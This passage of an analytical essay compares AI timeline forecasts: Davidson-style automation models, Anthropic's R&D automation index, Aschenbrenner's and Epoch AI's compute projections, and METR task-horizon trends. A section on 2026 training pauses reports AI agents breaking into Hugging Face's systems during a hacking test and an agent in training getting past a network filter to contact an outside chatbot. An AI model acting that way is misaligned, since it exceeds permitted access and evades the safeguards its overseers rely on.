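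A plain average of the three dates is about 2030, so the mean effectively treats the scenarios as equally likely. By November 2026 the aggressive scenario had almost certainly failed, since no company claimed anything close to full automation of cognitive work. The other two dates average 2031 or 2032.

### The wait without feedback

The standard formula shows how much of the new date comes from feedback. Going from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP at 12x a year takes:

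T = ln(2 × 10³² / 10²⁷) / ln 12 = 12.2 / 2.48 = 4.9 years

Counting from late 2024, this gives late 2029, only about a year after the full model's date. At the 10.7x a year that Alexander used, the wait is three months longer. Feedback has little effect on the recalculated date because effective compute is already growing fast, but it matters much more for what happens afterwards. In the recalculated model, the effective compute of the largest run grows by about ten orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029, compared with five over the previous six years.

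The starting share also matters less than one might expect. A higher share lowers the requirement because AI has already covered more of the distance. The table spreads the first two orders of magnitude evenly over the logarithm of the share, from 1% to 20%, which reproduces Crox's figure for 2.5%.

| Share of AI research tasks automated in 2024 | Effective FLOP for full automation | Wait at 12x a year | Wait at 2.5x a year |
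|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10³³ | 5.6 years | 15 years |
| 2.5% | 2 × 10³² | 4.9 years | 13 years |
| 10% | 3 × 10³¹ | 4.1 years | 11 years |

A tenfold disagreement about what AI could do in 2024 changes the projected date by a year and a half at the faster rate. The width of the gap is a bigger source of error. With a starting share of 1% and the gap of eight orders of magnitude in Crox's conservative scenario, the wait is 7.4 years even if growth never slows.

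### Anthropic's automation index

In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, reports the percentage of the company's research and development that its own model, Claude, carries out. This figure looks like a test of Crox's scenario.

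The index rates work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

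Anthropic's 26% and Crox's 20% measure different things, although the numbers are close. Davidson's definition requires AI to be able to replace the people who do a task, whereas in Anthropic's index a person still supervises the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's figure is zero if "automated" means that nobody is involved, and over 90% if it includes close collaboration.

Supervision also reduces the gain in speed. If AI took over 26% of a laboratory's work and needed no supervision, Davidson's formula would give at least 1.35 times as much research. If supervising took half as long as doing the work, the minimum would be 1.15 times.

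The percentages also have different denominators. Davidson counts tasks by their value in 2020, whereas Anthropic rates the work its staff and models were doing in 2026. Suppose AI takes over tasks that made up 10 of a laboratory's 100 units of work, and the laboratory then does three times as much of them because they cost less. Those tasks now make up 30 of 120 units, or 25%, although AI has automated only 10% of the original work.

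The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is much faster than anything in Crox's scenario for 2026. This is likely because a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, so a modest improvement in Claude moved much of it to AL4 at once. Extrapolating that rise to a date for 100% would be a mistake, because the index does not measure how hard the remaining work is.

The ratings are uncertain. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based them on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work is risky.

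Outside checks have not settled the matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined non-public Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

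Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect automation in real laboratories. Among other things, they propose tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. This is closer to Davidson's percentage because it weights work by what companies pay for it, but the data would have to come from the companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that evidence on AI research automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and its *When AI Builds AI* calls those releases "patchy".

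### Objections to the model

Users of the interactive version enter a compute requirement for full automation and the size of the gap, and a formula sets all the other thresholds. This can produce odd results, such as an earlier surge in investment when the hardest tasks turn out to need more compute. Suppose new evidence suggests that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, while the easiest 20% need the same as before. A user would raise the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widen the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, which keeps the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP. But the formula also stretches the distances below 20%, so the threshold for 5% falls to about a twelfth of its previous value, and the surge in investment comes about two and a half years earlier.

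Davidson answers that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too, so some link makes sense. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify this particular formula, which he chose partly for convenience. He expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the model makes it half as large.

In the model, a wider gap brings full automation sooner if nothing else changes. Similar doubts apply here, because whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make AI less useful to the researchers working on them. The date also depends heavily on how much unautomated tasks hold back the rest. With Davidson's value for this bottleneck, AI that automates half of research can multiply output by up to 8. A moderately stronger bottleneck lowers that limit to 3.5 and, combined with a wider gap, can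 make full automation later instead of sooner.

The model includes some physical limits. Davidson assumed that machinery would constrain chip research and that a shortage of computing power for experiments would constrain research on algorithms, so progress would remain limited even with unlimited AI researchers. He called his estimates of the limits on chip research and the economy a "wild guess".

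The model also omits other factors, including the supply of training data and the delay between building a system and using it. Davidson expected short delays inside AI research, where there are few regulations and no wary customers. He nevertheless thought going from 20% to 100% would take about 30% longer than in the simulations. He also added ten percentage points to the chance that it would take less than a year, mainly because progress might come in a jump.

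New kinds of work are harder to model. Automating every task people did in 2020 would not automate the whole economy if people had since moved to tasks AI could not do. Davidson suggested including any such tasks in the compute requirement and assuming a stronger bottleneck. But the requirement then depends on which jobs exist when AI meets it, so a forecaster would have to predict much of the transition before using the model to date it.

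## Projections of training runs to 2027 and 2030

Cotra and Davidson each started from an estimate of how much compute human-level AI would need, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI started from the growth of training runs. In 2024 Aschenbrenner used this growth to argue that AGI could arrive by 2027. In 2025 Epoch AI extended the same trend to 2030, but said that the extrapolation could not show when AGI would arrive.

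### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his forecast in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He used "AGI" to mean a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected it to be able to do almost any remote job, though robotics might take longer.

Aschenbrenner compared two four-year periods. In the first, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, training compute grew from about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to somewhere between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He put this increase at 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and added one or two more for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He roughly compared GPT-2's abilities to those of a preschooler and GPT-4's to those of a smart high-school student.

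Leopold Aschenbrenner expected larger computers to increase effective compute by two or three orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and better algorithms to add another one to three. His best guess for the total was about five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold increase. Since this was as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he expected a similar improvement in ability, which would take models from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert.

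He estimated that each trend adds about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they add only four orders of magnitude in four years. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and at the same rates the total from then until the end of 2027 is 5.4 orders of magnitude.

Aschenbrenner did not count a third kind of progress, which he called "unhobbling", because he could not measure it on the same scale. Unhobbling means removing handicaps that keep a model from using what it has learned. Letting a model reason step by step, for example, improved its results on mathematics problems more than a tenfold increase in compute would have. On a set of METR's tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 5% in its raw form to 20% at release and nearly 40% with better tools and further training.

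Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain of this kind to come from longer reasoning. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Reasoning for millions of tokens, an increase of four orders of magnitude, would correspond to months. In the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, the longer reasoning would be worth about three orders of magnitude of training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months after the essay appeared, so he was right about where the next gains would come from.

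He also had an argument for an early date that does not depend on the comparison with schoolchildren. Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, and he thought forecasters should spread that uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of years. AGI is then most likely to arrive in the years when effective compute grows fastest. If the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by five orders of magnitude every four years, the chance of reaching it is about 6% a year. If growth later slows to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the chance falls to about 1% a year.

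Aschenbrenner expected such a drop in the early 2030s, once spending had reached what companies could afford and chip designers had finished specialising chips for AI. This is a good reason to think AGI is more likely in the late 2020s than in any later period of the same length, but a much weaker reason to expect it by 2027. In the example, the five orders of magnitude up to 2027 give a 25% chance.

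### Whether equal steps bring equal gains

The case for 2027 depends on the next five orders of magnitude improving models as much as the last five did. School ages are a poor scale for testing this, and Aschenbrenner himself called the comparison flawed. He said models were developing at about three times the pace of a child. Four more years at that pace would turn an 18-year-old into a 30-year-old, but people change far less between 18 and 30 than between preschool and 18.

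Under scaling laws, a model's prediction error, above some minimum, shrinks by about the same factor each time compute grows tenfold. If the factor were 0.8, five tenfold increases would reduce this error from 100 to 33, and five more would reduce it from 33 to 11. Both reductions are about 67 percent, but the first is 67 points and the second is 22. Nobody has established whether the percentage or the number of points corresponds to a gain in useful ability, so scaling laws do not show whether the later increases in compute would add as much ability as the earlier ones.

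Aschenbrenner answered that test scores also improve steadily with compute, and that seeing this is usually a matter of "finding the right log-log graph". Such a graph helps a developer predict the next score. But if forecasters choose the axes because they make the line straight, its straightness is not evidence that equal stretches of the line have the same practical value.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that models gain about 14 percentage points on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase, the size of jump Aschenbrenner had in mind, would add 70 points. That is nearly the entire range between guessing, which earns 25% on a test with four options, and a perfect score. Differences in compute account for less than half of the variation in GPQA scores between models.

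Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling on individual tests by combining many of them into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If training compute grew 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for both groups, each order of magnitude corresponded to about 20 points at the frontier and 9 for the others. The shift to reasoning models, which Aschenbrenner had left out of his count, therefore more than doubled the gain per order of magnitude. His conclusion may still prove right, but the count alone is not enough to support it.

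The closest thing to a direct test of Aschenbrenner's definition came in November 2026, just over a year before his forecast period ended. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch staff gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, real tasks from their own jobs, and that none met the standard they expect of an employee.

### His table of clusters against the real ones

Aschenbrenner's hardware forecasts are much easier to check. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from his series *Situational Awareness*, projects the size of the largest cluster (a group of linked chips that can train one model) for every second year to 2030.

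| Year | Size relative to GPT-4's cluster | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1x | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 10x | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100x | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 1,000x | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
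| 2030 | 10,000x | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

The first row comes from reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, each a third to a half as fast as an H100. Each later row has ten times as many H100 equivalents as the one before, at one kilowatt each. At GPT-4's prices, the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumed that computing per dollar would improve by about 35% a year, which over eight years reduces the cost to roughly $450 billion. He therefore allowed for other costs to rise in his figure of over $1 trillion, and he did expect that developers would have to build their own power plants.

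The 2024 row was accurate. By Epoch AI's count, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 H100 equivalents that September. By February 2025, xAI had doubled it, and it needed about 300 MW. The first half therefore probably used about 150 MW, somewhat more than the table's figure.

The 2026 row has also held up. Epoch AI estimates that in mid-2026 the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100 equivalents, used 1.1 GW and had cost $35 billion. By November, xAI's Colossus 2 had overtaken it with 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Aschenbrenner guessed that total AI investment worldwide would be $500 billion in 2026, but the actual figure is approaching $1 trillion.

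The 2028 row is harder to judge. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would pass 10 million H100 equivalents in mid-2028. But the largest planned site that Epoch AI mentions, Meta's Hyperion, should have only 3.7 million in January 2028, when the trend would give about 6 million. Developers could make up the difference by training one model across several sites.

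The table probably overstates the power needed in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the largest site's power doubles every ten months and its computing capacity every seven. Computing per watt has therefore improved by about 1.4x a year, whereas Aschenbrenner kept it constant. If that rate continued after 2026, a cluster of 100 million H100 equivalents would need about 24 GW instead of 100 GW.

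A large data center also does not prove that anyone has carried out an equally large training run. Suppose a developer used the whole of Colossus 2 for two months, with each H100 equivalent running at 30% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

1.5 × 10⁶ × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds = 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That would be 60 to 300 times GPT-4's training compute, in line with the table's factor of 100. Grok 4's training run, the largest Epoch AI has estimated, is less than a quarter of that size.

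### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, assumes that training compute will keep growing by a factor of four to five each year. The largest training run in 2030 would then use about 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI described as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. A computer capable of such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need about 10 GW of power.

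The factor of 1,000 implies a starting point of 10²⁶ FLOP, but Grok 4 used five times as much in 2025. Measured from Grok 4, 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times larger, and the date formula gives:

T = ln(200) / ln(5) = 5.30 / 1.61 = 3.3 years

Counting from July 2025, training runs would reach Epoch AI's figure in late 2028. If compute grew 4x a year, they would reach it in the spring of 2029, so growth could slow considerably and they would still get there by the end of 2030.

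Aschenbrenner's table implies nearly the same amount of compute as Epoch AI's forecast. Multiplying GPT-4's training compute by 10,000 gives between 8 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The two forecasts differ mainly in what they conclude from this amount. Epoch AI expects another improvement as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but gives two reasons why this cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive. Existing tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and on some tasks models had not yet improved enough for anyone to fit a trend. Closing the remaining gaps might take more compute, or a new method that no compute trend can predict.

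Epoch AI also considered whether developers would run out of text. Datasets for language models have grown 2.7x a year, and people have written an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens of public text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If datasets kept growing at that rate from Llama 3's size, they would reach the lower estimate in 2026 and the upper one in 2028.

Aschenbrenner thought there was a real chance that progress would stall at this point. Epoch AI expects developers to continue by training on images, video and model-generated text. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, probably trained its reasoning model R1 on trillions of tokens that the model produced from only tens of millions written by people. Such data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, so it may help less with other work.

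### What makes training compute grow 5x a year

Longer runs and better price-performance explain only part of the 5x growth. The largest language-model runs have become about 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and price-performance has been improving 1.49x a year, so spending on chips has to account for the rest:

5 = 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (price-performance) × 2.4 (spending)

Spending on chips has grown 2.4x a year and run length 1.4x. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.4x a year, which fits the 3.5x annual growth in training costs, although the periods do not match exactly. On a logarithmic scale, spending on chips accounts for a little over half of the growth in compute. Developers have gained little by keeping their chips busier. Epoch AI estimates from a sample of 22 models that the share of a chip's listed speed used in training has risen by only about 1.1x a year.

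The table shows what happens if some of these stop growing. It starts from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| What keeps growing | Growth in training compute per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Date of a 10²⁹ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and run length | 5x | 4.3 | Late 2028 |
| Spending and price-performance | 3.6x | 5.4 | Late 2029 |
| Compute only as fast as chip output | 2.5x | 7.5 | Spring 2031 |
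| Price-performance only | 1.49x | 17 | Late 2038 |

Price-performance has the most distant limit. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that found AI chips could improve at least another 50-fold. At 1.49x a year, that would take about ten years, although chipmakers might run into practical problems sooner.

### The nine-month limit on training runs

Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that chips and algorithms together become G times more efficient each year. A run of L years has to start L years before that date, with methods that are worse by a factor of G^L. Its effective compute is therefore proportional to L / G^L, which is largest when:

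L = 1 / ln(G)

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and the price-performance of chips improves 1.35x a year. G is then 4.05, and the limit L is 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the limit is between 6 and 14 months. With the newer figure of 1.49x for price-performance, it is 8 months.

Extending a training run beyond 8.6 months does not increase its effective compute, so the part of the 5x growth that comes from longer runs should end there. A run twice that long, about 17 months, gives only 26% less effective compute. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which reduces the loss from starting early.

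Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach the limit on run length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. By that trend, a typical frontier run in mid-2025 would have lasted four to five months. *AI in 2030*, however, mentions reports that frontier runs had settled at about two months. If those reports are right, run length stopped contributing to compute growth well before developers reached the limit, and the 3.6x row of the table already applies. Developers could then still quadruple the compute of a run once by extending it to eight months.

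### Spending and construction times

Spending can grow quickly as long as AI earns money. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI had assumed that leading developers' revenue would triple each year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI put the world's capital spending on AI in 2026 at almost 1% of world output. This spending now takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profit. Once the leading labs can no longer expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips, growing compute 4x a year would require this spending to more than double annually, even as chips got cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which is also Aschenbrenner's figure for that year.

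Aschenbrenner pointed to precedents such as British railway investment in the 1840s, which totaled about 40% of a year's GDP over a decade, or some 4% a year. But investing $8 trillion in a single year would take about 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up the whole economy. If so, the trend depends on the outcome it is supposed to predict.

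Large projects also take longer to build. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a laboratory has to wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| Main task | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
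| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, the wait grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. This slows growth because investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once. They will probably pay for one increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next.

At the time, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. If waits did not lengthen, it would reach $1 trillion in ln(67) / ln(2.2), or 5.3 years, around the end of 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for longer waits moves the date to about 2035. The increase from $15 billion is less than two orders of magnitude, so adding one year for each would delay the date by less than two years. Epoch AI's delay is longer because its delays accumulate from one stage to the next.

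Epoch AI acknowledged that this estimate is uncertain. Builders finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a laboratory can apply for permits before it has the money. Spending has not slowed since then either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, both faster than the 2.2x that Epoch AI had extrapolated. This does not refute the argument, because the longest waits begin at $300 billion and neither company is close to that. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

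### Chip output and the share of the leading laboratories

Laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the chip industry increases its output only by taking a larger share of that output. The 2.5x annual growth in the computing power of chips sold appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found the slowdown statistically insignificant, and it may reflect a pause before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips begin.

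In 2025 the largest training runs each used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips while running. If runs stop getting longer, their compute can grow 5x a year only if they use 5x more computing power each year. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing 2.5x a year, so the share needed for one run would double annually, reaching 40% after four years and 80% after five. No developer has close to that share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half.

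OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and with better chips, its computing power grew about fourfold each year. The world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies start with 20% of the total and their computing power grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world's total grows only 2.5x a year, they would need all of it by the middle of 2029.

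Laboratories also need chips to serve their customers, and according to *AI in 2030*, developers have used 60% to 80% of their compute to run models. Epoch AI argued that this use would not hold back training, because a better-trained model needs less computing to do the same work. It also expected that laboratories could move chips from other uses to keep training compute growing 5x a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slowed. Demand in 2026 makes that harder. Epoch AI finds that use of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to run them, and the price of renting a chip has risen by about 30% this year.

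Together, these limits make 5x growth unlikely to last until 2030 and point to a slowdown between 2027 and 2029. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then. Even with constant spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers would still find better algorithms.

### Missing estimates and the pauses of 2026

The recent growth rate of training compute is uncertain because Epoch AI has few estimates for closed models after early 2025. The 5x trend may have continued through 2026, but the evidence comes from spending and data centers.

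The newest model no longer always uses the most training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute. GPT-5 was still the more capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training it to reason, which at the time improved results more cheaply than a larger initial run. The size of the largest run can therefore be a poor guide to what the best model can do. This one case does not end the trend toward larger runs, since Grok 4 set a new record for training compute a month before GPT-5 was released.

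In 2026 developers also deliberately paused some training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

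A longer interruption began in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a network filter on the 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. It said it would resume only once confident in additional safeguards, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause did not keep newer models from outside users for long, since Epoch AI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. However, OpenAI may have trained much of that model before the pause, so the test does not establish when it resumed training or whether it lifted every restriction.

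Pauses of this length hardly affect the forecasts. With growth of 5x a year, a delay of two weeks lowers the compute expected on a given date by 6%, and a delay of three months lowers it by a third. Both reductions are too small to detect while estimates for the largest models are missing. New chips keep arriving during a pause, so a developer can catch up afterwards with a larger run. A lasting policy of slower training would matter more, because Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both assumed that developers would use the compute they could afford. If laboratories leave some of it idle for safety reasons, data centers and chip sales will no longer predict the size of training runs.

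## Forecasts of task length when compute growth slows

Some forecasters now use the task horizon to estimate how much AI progress would slow if training compute grew more slowly from the late 2020s. A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR developed the measure, and in November 2025 three researchers used it to estimate how much slower compute growth would delay AI's ability to complete longer tasks.

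### From the brain to a measured ability

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released a model that uses METR's task horizon to forecast when AI will automate programming. The group thought forecasts based on the brain's computing power had a surprisingly good record. But it argued that forecasters now had better evidence of how much compute advanced AI needs, because they could extend the observed trend of improvement on long tasks.

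The change affects the effective compute required for an Automated Coder more than the projected supply of compute, researchers and algorithms. The AI Futures Project explained in a later update that the original model uses the horizon to set this requirement. The model still projects those inputs to estimate when a developer will meet it.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone falls well short of human-level AI because it covers only one kind of work.

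### How METR measures a task horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has each model attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours in minutes.

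To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person takes, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. These imply a b of about 0.8. On the same curve, the horizon would be about 27 minutes at 95% success and three minutes at 99%.

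The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that the 50% horizon exaggerates what people can rely on a model to do. The choice of success rate matters less for forecasting dates, because the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate. Mythos's 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, which means a delay of 10 to 17 months at the growth rates below.

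### Seven months or four

METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3x growth a year. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists task horizons that show the same change. GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks in March 2023, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, managed 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and GPT-5 managed three-hour tasks in August 2025. The doubling time was therefore six months from GPT-4 to o1 and less than four months from o1 to GPT-5.

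This table extends both trends from Mythos, taking a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Task length and success rate | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | Early 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| One month at 80% | Summer 2029 | Early 2028 |
| One year at 50% | Spring 2030 | Summer 2028 |
| One year at 80% | Autumn 2031 | Spring 2029 |

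*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster rate would be temporary and that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been using very little of their compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount quickly, but they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share.

Some doublings of task length are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 fell in the easier range, while GPT-5's gain came entirely above it, so the recent acceleration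 is probably larger than the doubling times suggest.

Many experts expected growth in task length to slow sharply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel forecast when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. When the survey opened in April, the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were 1.5 hours long. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours by autumn 2027. Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, already within the range that the median experts and superforecasters had predicted for the end of the year.

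### The limits of the task suite

The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. To estimate the length of task a model can complete, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models now complete some of the hardest. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The upper limit is 3.7 doublings above the lower, or more than two years of progress at the slower rate.

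The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on LessWrong) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift a forecast by eight months at the slower rate. It would be worse if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because that could distort the doubling time itself.

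It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer can score every task, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few have a penalty for mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small, unrepresentative sample of people.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The trend is therefore best supported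 for work that a computer can check.

### How Whitfill's model links the horizon to compute

None of these extrapolations includes compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adds it, based on two observations. Between 2019 and 2025, the task horizon and the compute developers used for research (training runs and experiments) each grew at a constant rate. For OpenAI, the company for which the most data is available, the two rates were nearly the same.

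Their first equation assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much additional experiments increase progress. A positive β means each percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

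Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when A^β grows more slowly, so it settles where the two grow equally fast. A's growth rate is then λ/β times E's. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months at current growth rates.

They also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of research compute, so that both grow as fast as the total. Combining the equations then gives:

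growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The growth rates here are logarithmic. γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Since the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

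Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and set λ/β to 0.95. With these values, ten times the training compute would multiply the horizon by 2.8 if the algorithms stayed the same. Ten times the research compute would multiply it by nearly eight, including the effect of the better algorithms that come from more experiments.

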